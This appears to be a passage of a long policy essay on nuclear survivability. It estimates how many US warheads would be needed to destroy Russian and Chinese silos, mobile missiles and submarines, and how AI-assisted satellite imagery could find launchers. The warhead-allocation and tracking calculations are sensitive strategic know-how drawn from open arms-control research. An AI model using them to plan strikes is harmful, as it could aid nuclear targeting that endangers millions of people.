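|---|---|---|
| Silos | about 126 | 368 when finished |
| Warheads for silo missiles | up to 534 | about 221 |
| Warheads per silo | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Attacking warheads needed, at two per silo | 252 | 736 |
| Share of deployed US warheads | 14% | 42% |
| Attacking warheads per warhead targeted | 0.5 | 3.3 |

The Chinese figure of 221 is the estimated total of 409 ICBM warheads minus the 188 on trucks. It includes up to 160 warheads that may not yet be near the silos.

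### What an attack would use up

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads. About 300 are at American bomber bases and 100 are short-range bombs in Europe. Aircraft would take hours to reach a silo, so a surprise attack would have to rely on the 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles. Attacking Russia's silos would use 18 percent of those warheads, and attacking China's would use 54 percent.

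An attack on both countries' silos would take 988 warheads, leaving 382 for submarine bases, airfields, command posts and missile trucks. An attack on China's silos alone would leave 634 missile warheads, enough for its 132 ICBM trucks only if nearly everything went well. By Glaser and Fetter's 2016 figures, an attacker would need 4 to 12 warheads for each truck it caught on the road, or 528 to 1,584 for all 132.

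The United States could relax this limit fairly quickly. It has about 1,930 more warheads in reserve, although several hundred of them are due to retire before 2030. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, writes that without New START the United States and Russia could each add hundreds of deployed warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Geist cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that increasing the American force to 3,000 deployed warheads on existing missiles and bombers would cost about $100 million, very little for a nuclear budget. Attacking China's silos would then use up a quarter of the deployed American force instead of 42 percent.

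Spreading warheads over more silos, as China does, forces an attacker to use more warheads, but it does not by itself increase the number of silo warheads that survive. If the attacker has two warheads for every silo, and one in ten of its missiles fails, about 4 percent of silo warheads would survive in each country, or on average about 21 in Russia and nine in China.

Russia's surviving warheads would also come in larger groups. There is about an 80 percent chance that at least one of the 40 SS-18s would survive, and a single fully loaded one could deliver ten warheads. But this concentration also helps an attacker with a few warheads to spare. Aiming a third warhead at each SS-18 silo would take only 40 more warheads and would cut the average number of surviving Russian warheads from 21 to between eight and nine.

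### Empty silos as a way to absorb warheads

China may never have meant to fill all of its silos. When the first field became public, the missile expert Jeffrey Lewis suggested that China might be planning a "shell game", in which it would hide a few missiles among many silos, according to The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*. Geist describes a related possibility, a "warhead sink", in which China would rely on its trucks and submarines to retaliate, while the silos would mainly absorb American warheads.

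The shell game was originally an American idea. A Carnegie Endowment (2011) commentary describes President Jimmy Carter's approval of a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 silos. At two warheads per silo, the Soviet Union would have needed 9,200 warheads to be sure of destroying them all. The United States never built the system, and China considered something similar in the 1980s, according to The National Interest's *Why Is China Building over a Hundred Nuclear Missile Silos*. The MX plan had 23 silos for each missile. If China has filled 100 of its 320 new silos, it has about three for each missile.

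However, an attacker does not have to target empty silos, and Geist himself suggests that remote sensing or other intelligence could show where the missiles are. Kristensen and colleagues add that American strategy does not require threatening every silo at once.

How much the attacker would gain depends on how often it misidentifies a silo. Suppose that 100 of the 320 new silos hold missiles. Attacking all 320 would take 640 warheads and leave about four missiles. If an AI system recognised 95 percent of the loaded silos and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the empty ones, the attacker would aim at 117 silos and use 234 warheads, 406 fewer. But it would leave five loaded silos untouched, and about nine missiles would survive instead of four. An attacker that cared mainly about its supply of warheads would accept this, but one that feared losing even a few cities would probably still strike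 every silo, using 440 warheads on empty ones.

The information would also have to be recent, because crews could fill an empty silo after the last good picture of it.

### The dispute over loading

The Pentagon claimed in its December 2025 report on China's military that China had loaded more than 100 of the new silos. In the previous year's edition, it had said only that China had loaded "at least some". Schneider thinks the true number is closer to 150, because the Pentagon says China has 550 ICBM launchers and 400 missiles. But subtracting 400 from 550 gives the number of launchers without missiles, and some of the 400 missiles may be in storage, so the calculation is weak evidence for any particular figure.

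*The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda 2026) suggests that the Pentagon may be relying on human sources or intercepted signals, which would explain why the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cannot confirm the claim from pictures. American totals can also mislead, because a "launcher" need not contain a missile. FAS's *STRATCOM Says China Has More ICBM Launchers Than The United States* calculated that Strategic Command could reach its figure for October 2022 only by counting nearly all the new silos, when no satellite photo had yet shown a missile being loaded into one.

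Even a silo with a missile in it may not be ready to retaliate. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds no public evidence that the missiles in China's new silo fields carry nuclear warheads. There is some evidence that China is practising to fire them. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that China launched several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could fire many silo missiles rapidly.

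AI might be able to determine from satellite images how many of China's silos are loaded. Loading a missile requires a long vehicle and an open silo, and China showed what is probably the loading vehicle at its September 2025 parade. Software could look for that vehicle at all 320 silos, every day and in years of archived images. If each loading had only a 5 percent chance of appearing in an image, an observer would expect to catch about five out of 100, and the chance of catching none would be about 0.6 percent. The lack of observed loadings is therefore hard to explain unless the crews deliberately avoid satellite passes or the Pentagon's number is too high.

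More frequent pictures, especially from radar satellites that work through cloud and darkness, would probably help more than better software, because a full silo looks the same as an empty one once the lid closes. China could also stage fake loadings with empty canisters. Warheads would be even harder to track, since two of the three fields have underground installations that might store them.

Pictures are much better evidence of construction. In December 2025 the commander of Russia's missile forces announced that crews had put the last Yars missile into its silo at the Kozelsk field, but satellite images from March 2026 showed two silos there where rebuilding had not started.

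### What the faulty lids revealed

In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that American intelligence had found corruption in China's rocket forces so serious that some silo lids did not open properly. That spring, FAS saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos in one of the new fields. The covers were too low for crews to load missiles underneath, so Kristensen and colleagues concluded that workers were probably repairing or replacing the lids. An AI system could draw the same conclusion and check every silo for similar signs, but it would need the corruption report as well as the images.

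A missile under a jammed lid cannot retaliate, even if every attacking warhead misses. For a time, part of China's new force may therefore have had a leak rate of zero regardless of what the United States did. The silos could still have absorbed American warheads if the United States had not known about the lids, but American intelligence apparently did know. The Pentagon later judged that the investigation had probably led China to repair the silos and had made the force readier.

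The episode also makes the Pentagon's claim about loading somewhat more believable. A satellite picture would not normally show that a closed lid was defective, so the United States probably had another source inside or close to the rocket forces. A source like that might also know which silos are loaded. AI could help analysts combine such reports with images and intercepted messages, which seems a more promising way to identify loaded silos than image analysis alone.

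### Better accuracy and better information

Russia loses more warheads when an attacker's accuracy improves. If the attacker aims two warheads at each silo and one missile in ten fails, perfect accuracy would cut the average number of surviving Russian silo warheads from 21 to about five, and the Chinese number from nine to about two. But silos are a larger part of China's deterrent, holding about 46 percent of the Chinese warheads that can reach the continental United States. Russia's silos hold only about 19 percent of its deployed warheads if its trucks carry full loads.

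Greater accuracy could also allow conventional missiles to disable silos. Snyder calculates that a Tomahawk cruise missile that lands within about three metres of its aim point half the time would have a 99.8 percent chance of disabling a silo hardened to 1,500 psi. Under less favourable assumptions, including a typical miss of four metres, the chance falls to 80 percent. Geist expects machine vision and better terminal guidance to make such weapons more practical. An attacker could then save its nuclear warheads for other targets, and China's empty silos would use up only conventional missiles.

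Distance and flight time both make silos harder to strike with cruise missiles. Snyder thinks American cruise missiles could reach silos in either country from plausible launch points, but Kristensen and colleagues place China's new silo fields beyond their range. A Tomahawk takes nearly two hours to fly its full 1,600 kilometres. If the defender noticed hundreds of them coming, it would have time to launch its own missiles before they arrived.

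Better information about which silos are loaded would hurt China far more than Russia. Russia keeps its silo missiles armed and ready to launch within minutes, so an attacker gains little by checking which silos are full. If the United States knew for certain that China had filled only 100 of the new silos, it could ignore the other 220. Assuming all 48 DF-5 silos are full, the attack would then take 296 warheads instead of 736, not many more than the 252 needed for Russia. China could remove that advantage by loading the remaining silos, but it would need another 220 missiles and warheads for them.

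## Road-mobile missiles: forests and garrisons against mountains and tunnels

In peacetime a missile truck usually sits in a garage at its garrison. When its crew receives an alert, it drives out with a column of support vehicles. It might then hide under cover by day and drive to a new hiding place at night. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani mentions netting, bridges and tunnels as cover.

To destroy a mobile launcher, the attacker has to detect it, distinguish it from other vehicles such as timber lorries, track it as it moves, and hit it before it leaves. The launcher survives if any step fails. If each step works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the attacker destroys only 66 percent of the launchers.

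### How fast the search area grows

A truck that has driven off could be anywhere within a circle of area

*A* = π(*v* × *t*)²

where *v* is its speed and *t* is the time between the last sighting and the moment the weapon lands. Doubling either one quadruples the area. The time *t* includes the wait since a satellite last looked, the time analysts and commanders take to act on the picture, and the weapon's flight.

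The table shows the attacker's worst case, which is firing just before the satellite's next look at a truck driving at 40 km/h. It assumes a 14-minute flight, typical of a submarine-launched missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away, and no delay for analysis.

| Time between satellite looks | Time since last sighting when the weapon lands | Possible area |
|---|---|---|
| none (continuous tracking) | 14 minutes | 270 km² |
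| 10 minutes | 24 minutes | 800 km² |
| 1 hour | 74 minutes | 7,600 km² |
| 6 hours | 6 hours 14 minutes | 195,000 km² |

Taking satellite images every ten minutes instead of every hour cuts the area the truck could have reached by a factor of more than nine. That requires more satellites, but AI can also shrink the area by speeding up the analysis. If satellites take images every ten minutes and people then need half an hour to find the truck in them, the area is about 4,100 km². Software that finds the truck in one minute would cut it to about 870 km².

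Faster software cannot shorten the missile's flight, and during the flight alone the truck can move far enough to leave the attacker 270 km² to cover. To avoid having to cover that area, the attacker would need a weapon that can receive a new aim point in flight or recognise the truck on its own.

### The two truck forces

Russia has 198 mobile ICBMs: 180 Yars and 18 Topol-Ms. *Current status* (2026), a separate count of Russian forces, gives the same launcher numbers. China has 132: 104 DF-31As and DF-31AGs, with one warhead each, and 28 larger DF-41s, with up to three each. Kristensen and colleagues caution that some DF-41s may carry a single warhead to gain range, which would lower the total of 188 warheads on China's mobile missiles.

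| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile ICBMs | 198 | 132 |
| Warheads they can carry | 558 | 188 |
| Share of the country's ICBM warheads | 51% | 46% |
| Warheads per truck | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Trucks that must escape for ten warheads to arrive | 5 | 9 |

The last row assumes that four in five missiles work and that no defence intercepts them. An attacker who succeeded at each of the four steps 90 percent of the time would miss about 68 Russian trucks and 45 Chinese ones on average, which is far too many. To keep the average number missed below the last row of the table, the attacker would have to succeed at each step more than 98 percent of the time against China and more than 99 percent against Russia.

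China also has about 300 launchers for the intermediate-range DF-26, which can reach Guam. The missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, but China has only about 100 nuclear warheads for the DF-26 force, so most of the launchers probably have conventional missions. An attacker hunting for ICBMs would therefore have to sort through more than three times as many large missile trucks as there are mobile ICBM launchers.

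Image recognition should be able to tell a DF-26 from a DF-31AG, since the DF-26's truck has six axles and the DF-31AG's has eight. It could not determine whether a DF-26 carried a nuclear or conventional warhead. Some analysts think crews can swap the warhead even after loading the missile onto its truck, although Kristensen and colleagues expect the special equipment and staff needed for nuclear missions to limit this.

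That uncertainty could cause an unintended nuclear war. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong military reasons to attack DF-26s that threatened its bases. China might interpret the loss of nuclear-armed DF-26s as the start of a disarming strike, and Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces. The United States could also mistake preparations for a conventional DF-26 launch for preparations for a nuclear one. Better detection makes both errors more likely if it finds more launchers without identifying what they carry.

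### The cost of hitting a moving truck

The most detailed Chinese analysis of this contest is Li Bin's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007). Li, a nuclear-weapons specialist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, assumed a force of about 20 DF-31s and no Chinese early-warning system. He first asked whether the missile trucks could still survive by driving away if the United States could see all of them when it fired.

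A 100-kiloton warhead destroys a missile truck within about 2.9 kilometres. Li expected the trucks to keep to roads, so the attacker has to cover only the roads inside the circle. China then had 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of land. With a 14-minute flight, the number of warheads needed for each truck is

*n* = 0.0049 *v*²

with *v* in kilometres per hour. Where roads are so dense that the attacker must cover the whole circle, the number is about twice as high.

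Li estimated that destroying a truck moving at 20 km/h, the speed limit on China's lowest class of standard road in hilly country, would take 2 to 4 warheads. At 40 km/h it would take 8 to 16, and at 90 km/h, which Li considered technically challenging for such a heavy vehicle, 40 to 80. Li's figures for 40 km/h overlap with Glaser and Fetter's estimate of 4 to 12. At 16 warheads per truck, destroying 20 trucks would have taken 320, which the United States could easily spare. Li concluded that mobility alone could not protect such a small force once the attacker had found it.

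China now has more than six times as many mobile ICBMs. If destroying each one on the move takes 8 to 16 warheads, destroying all 132 would take 1,056 to 2,112. The United States has about 1,370 on its deployed ballistic missiles. Russia's 198 would take 1,584 to 3,168 by the same method, though Russia has fewer roads for its size, which would lower the number. A ten-minute delay between the last sighting and the launch would nearly triple all these figures. But if the trucks were moving at 20 km/h, an attacker with perfect tracking would still have enough warheads, since it would need at most 528 for China's missiles and 792 for Russia's.

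### Whether radar satellites could keep track

Li then asked whether radar satellites could track the trucks. Such a satellite can pick out moving vehicles because the echo from a vehicle that is approaching or receding comes back at a slightly different frequency. Li examined an American plan for 21 satellites at an altitude of about 1,000 kilometres. Each could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over, and could detect a vehicle approaching or receding at only 2.4 km/h.

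Li found several cheap ways to break the track:

- A truck can drive close to something tall. Beside a row of three-storey buildings, or below a hillside with a 45-degree slope, a satellite has roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing it. Trees on both sides of the road hide it almost completely.
- When the truck drives at nearly a right angle to the radar's line of sight, it is neither approaching nor receding, and the radar loses it for 36 to 100 seconds. If this happens at a busy junction, the radar may afterwards follow the wrong vehicle.
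- A flat-sided metal cabinet around the missile reflects most of the radar beam away from the satellite. If it cut the truck's radar reflection to a fiftieth, the United States would need 200 satellites instead of 21 for the same coverage.

The United States never built the 21-satellite system. Li thought 200 satellites would be too expensive, but that argument is weaker now that companies operate constellations of thousands. Extra satellites also help against hills and buildings. If each satellite in view has an independent one-in-four chance of seeing the truck, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one out of ten will see it. Extra satellites help much less against trees. Li assumed a radar with a wavelength of a few centimetres. Longer waves pass through leaves more easily, but they need a larger antenna to produce an equally sharp image.

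The attacker also has to keep track of each truck as it is handed over from one satellite to the next, about 28 times in a six-hour drive. If 99 percent of these handovers succeed, the attacker still loses track of a quarter of the trucks, or about 32 of China's 132. To lose fewer than nine, it would have to fail in no more than about one handover in 400. AI could help a great deal by recognising a truck again after a gap, from its size, its speed and the vehicles travelling with it.

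*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the idea with simulations. MacDonald designed several satellite constellations and ran each many times with random variations to see how often it detected the trucks. He then worked out how an attacker would cover the trucks' remaining possible locations with overlapping explosions, against an equally strong opponent and a weaker one. A system that could track the trucks needed 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars. In the late 1990s, Pentagon planners had hoped to run a similar system for 20 years for less than $10 billion.

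MacDonald concluded that such a system was unlikely to threaten mobile missiles, because countermeasures were cheap or already available. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, went further, arguing that earlier studies had greatly underestimated how hard tracking is because they implicitly assumed that crews would operate their trucks badly. The paper argued that mobile missiles could easily survive today with simple changes in how crews operate them. A grant proposal published as the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) attributes some of the optimism about radar to a misunderstanding of its three modes. One mode detects only moving targets, so it loses a truck that stops. Another has a narrow field of view, which may not include the truck.

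MacDonald's cost estimate is more likely to become outdated than his argument about countermeasures. If AI cut the cost of military hardware tenfold, as Pimpale expects, his estimate would fall from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which a superpower could afford. The countermeasures would still work and would also become cheaper. But they protect only crews who practise them every time they move, and neither country publishes enough about its exercises to show that its crews do.

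By late 2026 the United States had no publicly known constellation that could follow missile trucks continuously. It is working on satellites that track ground vehicles, but the largest recent contract, $4.16 billion awarded to SpaceX by the Space Force in spring 2026, is for radar satellites that track aircraft. The Space Force wants them in orbit by 2028. A radar that detects aircraft might not detect a truck moving at 20 km/h, because aircraft are many times faster and their echoes are easier to distinguish from those of the ground. But the programme could show whether small, mass-produced satellites can carry a powerful enough radar, which is also one of the main doubts about tracking trucks.

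### Forests, mountains and traffic

Russia's best natural cover is forest. Many of its mobile divisions are in or near wooded areas, where Li's results suggest that a radar satellite would rarely see a truck on a narrow road. Russia's long winter nights and frequent cloud hinder cameras but not radar. Li's radar satellites had orbits tilted at 53 degrees to the equator, so they spent a disproportionate amount of time near 53 degrees north, about the latitude of southern Siberia. This reduces the protection Russia gets from its northern latitude.

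China has more mountains and busier roads. The DF-31 that Li studied seems to have been small by design. He estimated its loaded weight at 55.7 tonnes, just under the limit of about 56 tonnes for ordinary Chinese roads, so it could mix with civilian traffic. The newer DF-31AG can also drive off-road.

Traffic makes launchers harder to identify, even for very good software. Suppose an AI system recognises 95 percent of China's 132 mobile ICBMs and mistakes one in a thousand other heavy trucks for a launcher. If the search area contains 100,000 of those trucks, the system flags 125 real launchers and 100 other trucks. An attacker would have to aim almost half its warheads at the wrong targets, many of them in populated areas. Russia's forest roads carry fewer trucks that could be mistaken for launchers, so a vehicle there is easier to identify once a satellite glimpses it.

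Both countries can add decoys. If China built one convincing dummy for each real launcher, an attacker that needed eight warheads per truck would need 1,056 more warheads. A dummy that only has to fool a camera is cheap, but the cost rises if it also has to fool radar and heat sensors and travel with a believable column of support vehicles. AI probably raises the standard a decoy has to meet, because software can compare all these signs at once and search months of pictures for trucks that never behave like the real ones.

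### Blinding or destroying the satellites

Russia has deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five of its seven mobile missile divisions. Its defence ministry says the laser covers the launchers' manoeuvres, which Kristensen and colleagues think may mean blinding spy satellites. A laser could dazzle a satellite's camera but would not stop radar. It would also have to dazzle every camera satellite that passed overhead, and using it might alert the United States that launchers were about to move.

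The United States says Russia is also developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. One nuclear explosion in orbit could damage many satellites, which would threaten even a constellation of hundreds. It would also damage Russia's own satellites, and Russia would have to use the weapon before it was attacked, which might provoke the attack it feared. The programme may also be in trouble. In April 2025 a satellite thought to be connected with it appeared to be spinning out of control.

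In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites in low orbit with a missile. Shooting satellites down one at a time could open gaps in a 21-satellite system but would do little against one with several hundred.

### Garrisons and the first hour

None of this protects a launcher that is still in its garage when the warheads arrive. In Pimpale's surprise-attack scenario, mobile launchers are fixed targets, and the attacker would need to track them by satellite only if the defender had raised its alert level beforehand.

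Russia loses more than China when an attacker destroys a garrison. Its mobile regiments have nine launchers each, so a Yars regiment hit in its garrison could lose up to 27 warheads. A Chinese DF-31AG brigade has about 12 single-warhead launchers, and several of these brigades divide them among three or four separate sites. China's DF-41s are more concentrated. Its 28 launchers, with up to 84 warheads, appear to belong to only about three bases.

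Several Russian garrisons are also unfinished. The newer missiles need more support vehicles than the old garages can hold, and construction at some sites has slowed or stalled. Kristensen and colleagues have seen support vehicles parked in the open under camouflage nets and whole brigades on temporary concrete lots.

Parking missile trucks in the open makes them easier to target and their departures easier to detect. A satellite cannot tell whether trucks are inside closed garages, but if they are parked outside, software can count them at every pass and raise an alarm as soon as some are missing. The attacker then knows roughly when the trucks left, so *t* in the area formula starts at minutes instead of days. Russia could exploit this by leaving dummies on the concrete, but so far the open lots look more like a construction delay than a deception.

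A garrisoned truck could still escape if its crew reacted fast enough. At 40 km/h, it would take a little over four minutes to drive 2.9 kilometres, out of range of one 100-kiloton warhead aimed at the garrison. If the missile took 14 minutes to arrive, the crew would have less than ten minutes to receive a warning and start driving. Pimpale thinks missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, which would leave the crew less than six. In a 2021 Chinese exercise, umpires told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its commander launched from where he was instead of driving away first, as the usual procedure required.

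### Tunnels and the two assumptions about alert

Kristensen and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion from Pimpale about China. They argue that China doesn't need to keep its missiles on alert in peacetime, because its launchers can shelter in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas. In their view, even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles.

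The rock above a tunnel helps protect missile trucks from blast and prevents satellites from seeing how many are inside. A truck can also wait there without moving, so the area formula doesn't apply until it comes out. But an attacker that knew all the entrances could try to collapse them and trap the trucks inside. Satellites can sometimes spot entrances during construction. FAS counted ten at two of China's new silo fields, although those tunnels may be for storing warheads. Older tunnels, dug before commercial satellites took sharp pictures, would be harder to find.

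The two arguments assume different alert levels, so each could be right about the situation it describes. Kristensen and colleagues expect rising tension to give China warning, so its launchers could be underground before an attack. Pimpale assumes a surprise attack. He agrees that an alerted force would be harder to destroy and that a defender could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, though he expects satellites and AI to find most of the trucks even then.

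The important unknown is how many launchers are away from their garages on an ordinary day. Li suggested that China could keep some hidden without causing alarm by occasionally moving a few to new hiding places in peacetime, in cloudy weather and along routes that satellites cover poorly. The missiles would travel without warheads, which smaller vehicles would bring later if China needed them. This would lower the risk of an accident, but China could not retaliate with a hidden missile until the warhead arrived.

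If each country always kept a tenth of its mobile ICBMs in the field and a surprise attack destroyed the rest, Russia would have about 20 trucks left and China 13. If the attacker then found and destroyed 66 percent of those, about seven Russian trucks would survive, more than the five needed to deliver ten warheads. China would have four or five left, about half of the nine it needs, and they could fire only if their warheads were already on board. To have nine left, China would have to keep about 26 trucks in the field, or hide its 13 so well that the attacker found no more than four.

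## Missile submarines and their protected home waters

The United States sends its missile submarines into the open Atlantic and Pacific, where they have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. Russia and China mostly keep theirs in bastions, defended sea areas near home. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to hear than American ones and that their bases lie close to American allies. American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, could therefore detect these submarines as they leave port.

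A country that keeps its missile submarines in a bastion gives them less room to hide but can protect them with its other forces. Radars and air-defence missiles on the coast keep enemy ships and patrol aircraft away, so attack submarines become the main threat. An intruding submarine has to rely on passive sonar, which only listens. Active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes, would reveal its presence. The defender can use active sonar freely, lay mines, and fix listening arrays to the seabed with cables running to shore.

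Stefanick describes a bastion as a place where the defender is much more likely to detect and track an intruder than elsewhere. The outer edge of Russia's Arctic bastion is about 2,400 kilometres long, and no navy can seal off an area that large.

### Searching a defended sea

If a submarine moves around at random, the chance that hunters find it within time *t* is

*P* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>, where *T* = *A* / (*n* × *W* × *v*)

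*T* is the time *n* hunters need to sweep the area *A* once, if each covers a strip of width *W* at speed *v*. The submarine may move into water the hunters have already searched, so one sweep has only a 63 percent chance of finding it.

Stefanick works through an example that fits either country. Five missile submarines patrol a bastion of 3 million square kilometres, each in its own region, and the United States knows where the regions are. Ten American attack submarines travel at 10 km/h and detect anything within 10 kilometres. They take 63 days to sweep the bastion once, and about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding any particular missile submarine. The chance that they have found all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 77 percent after 180 days.

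The example favours the hunters because it assumes that nobody interferes with them and that they never mistake anything else for a submarine. Searching both countries' bastions would occupy 20 of about 50 American attack submarines, which the navy would also need to protect aircraft carriers and, in a war over Taiwan, to sink Chinese ships.

A disarming strike would need a much faster search. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all five boats within two weeks, the hunters would have to detect them at about 170 kilometres instead of 10. A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated that in the Miyako Strait, a passage between Japanese islands, an American sonar array towed behind a ship could detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres. A large seabed array could detect one at 5 to 63 kilometres, or up to 90 if the submarine was moving fast.

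An attacker has to know where all the submarines are when it strikes, so finding them one after another is not enough. Each hunter must keep following the boat it has found. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but little information about its distance, so the hunter has to manoeuvre and compare directions from different positions to estimate how far away the boat is. This is difficult unless the hunter can move faster than its target without being heard.

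The defender is also searching for the attack submarines. If its sensors are three times as likely to detect an attack submarine on a given day as the attack submarine is to detect a missile submarine, the defender makes the first detection 75 percent of the time. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a possible follower past a seabed array, which Cold War analysts called "delousing".

Decoys slow the search further. Russia is developing the Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of about 1,400 kilometres. If a hunter picks up a false contact after every ten hours of searching and needs five hours to rule it out, the search takes 50% longer.

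The sea itself adds noise and other obstacles to detection. Shipping has raised background noise in the Barents Sea by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in acoustic power each time. In the deep part of the South China Sea, the noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is also shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it covers.

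Sea ice helps protect Russia's submarines in particular. In winter it can cover about 1 million of the 1.5 million square kilometres of the Sea of Okhotsk, Russia's Pacific bastion. Aircraft cannot drop listening buoys through solid ice, and the ice hides the water underneath from radar. In 2016 Russia's newer Borei-class submarines patrolled under the Arctic ice for two months.

### What one missed submarine could deliver

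Russia has five Delta IV submarines, built between 1985 and 1992, and eight Boreis. The Delta IVs all belong to the Northern Fleet, while the Boreis are split between the Northern and Pacific fleets. Kristensen and colleagues expect one boat of each class to be in maintenance at any time. They estimate that Russia has 704 warheads deployed on the other 11, or four on each boat's 16 missiles. Borei missiles can carry six warheads each, so a fully loaded Borei would have 96.

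China has six Type 094 submarines, which normally operate from Hainan, an island in the South China Sea. Each has 12 missiles. According to Kristensen and colleagues, American intelligence has not explicitly said that the current missile, the JL-3, actually carries more than one warhead.

| | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | 13 | 6 |
| Missiles per boat | 16 | 12 |
| Warheads per boat | 64, or up to 96 on a Borei | about 12 |
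| Submarine warheads | 704 | 72 |
| Share of the country's warheads | 39% of deployed | 12% of stockpile |
| Warheads launched by one missed boat, if four in five missiles work | 51, or up to 77 | about 10 |

If an attack missed one Chinese submarine, that submarine could therefore just reach the ten-warhead threshold used earlier, provided it was carrying warheads (which is uncertain in peacetime), was within range and met no missile defence. One missed Russian submarine would exceed the threshold about five times over.

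Even a small missile defence widens this gap. About 40 of the 51 Russian warheads would get past the 44 interceptors described earlier, if each interceptor had a 30 percent chance of hitting. The United States could fire four interceptors at each of ten Chinese warheads, so only two or three warheads would get through. It could miss two Chinese boats and still expect only about nine warheads to arrive, but missing a single Russian boat would put the total far above the threshold.

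The number of boats at sea matters as much as what they carry. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each boat on patrol, it has a 59 percent chance of destroying them all when Russia has five on patrol, and a 90 percent chance when China has one.

The Pentagon says China began "near-continuous" patrols in 2021. Kristensen and colleagues take this to mean that at least one boat goes out intermittently, which fits what they see in satellite images. On March 8, 2026, images showed all six boats in port, four at Hainan and two at the shipyard where China builds them, so an attacker that day would not have had to search the sea. China has a submarine tunnel at its Hainan base, and images from 2025 and 2026 show boats entering or leaving it three times. It is unclear how well the tunnel would protect them from an attack.

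### Why range puts China's submarines in the wrong sea

Russian submarines can fire at the United States without leaving their bastions. Washington, DC is about 6,700 kilometres over the Arctic from the Kola Peninsula, where the Northern Fleet keeps its missile submarines.

China's JL-3 has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres. Seattle, one of the nearest large cities in the continental United States, is about 11,000 kilometres from southern Hainan and about 8,600 from the Bohai, a nearly enclosed gulf in northern China. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that the JL-3 can hit the northwestern United States from northern Chinese waters but cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea. A submarine would have to sail past northeastern Japan to hit Washington, D.C.

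Stefanick, by contrast, thinks the missile could reach much of the western United States from both seas. The distances support Kristensen and colleagues, unless the missile's range exceeds public estimates. If they are right and the boats stay in the South China Sea, the number of Chinese warheads that can reach the continental United States falls from 481 to 409.

The Bohai is a poor place to hide a large submarine. Its average depth is 18 metres, and missile submarines are close to 13 metres in diameter. Parts of the gulf are between 25 and 50 metres deep, but a submarine has to keep its cooling-water inlets clear of the mud. Thin winter ice and heavy traffic to four of China's ten largest ports restrict the space further. Stefanick therefore expects the Bohai to be only a small part of China's patrol area.

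But the shallow water would hamper an American attack submarine too, and China could mine the approaches. Stefanick puts the gulf's area at only about 96,000 square kilometres, so China could watch it far more thoroughly than Russia can watch the Barents Sea.

The trip north from Hainan is dangerous. It covers about 3,300 kilometres, much of it through crowded shipping lanes, and takes two weeks at a quiet 5 knots. The direct route goes through the Taiwan Strait, which is mostly 60 to 70 metres deep and would probably be a battlefield in the war that prompted the move. China could avoid the trip by keeping some boats in the north. Since May 2025, satellite images have periodically shown a Type 094 at Jianggezhuang, an old submarine base on the Yellow Sea, but Kristensen and colleagues do not know why it is there.

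Russia's Pacific boats have a milder version of the same problem. Their base on the Kamchatka Peninsula opens directly onto the Pacific, and they must sail about 850 kilometres south to enter the Sea of Okhotsk through the Kuril Islands. An American submarine could try to follow them on the way. The Northern Fleet's boats can go straight into the Barents Sea, although their bases are now within 200 kilometres of NATO territory because Finland has joined the alliance.

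### Following submarines from port

In the Cold War the United States often avoided having to search for Soviet missile submarines by following them from the moment they left port. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". He said an American attack submarine trailed every Soviet boat at sea. The US Maritime Strategy of 1986 openly stated that American attack submarines would threaten Soviet missile boats inside their bastions.

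Jeremiah's account is strong evidence that tracking a whole fleet was once possible without modern AI. It is weaker evidence that every boat would have been sunk in a war, because it is the recollection of an officer on the side doing the tracking. Conditions have also changed since then. American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones, so they could follow closely unnoticed. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, almost twice as many as now.

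The United States has lost most of its advantage in quietness over Russia. In 2021 an American general said Russia's newest cruise missile submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones, and US naval intelligence has rated the Borei only marginally noisier than those Russian submarines. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its Cold War lead over Russia or China.

China's submarines are further behind in quietness. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first Type 094s were two orders of magnitude louder than the quietest Russian and American missile submarines. If that means 100 times the acoustic power, and if sound weakens with the square of distance, hunters could detect an early Type 094 from ten times as far away as the quietest boats. In Stefanick's example, a detection range of 100 kilometres instead of 10 would cut the 180-day search to 18 days.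 Sound does not spread that evenly in real seas, and the two newest Type 094s are probably quieter, so 18 days is a rough lower limit.

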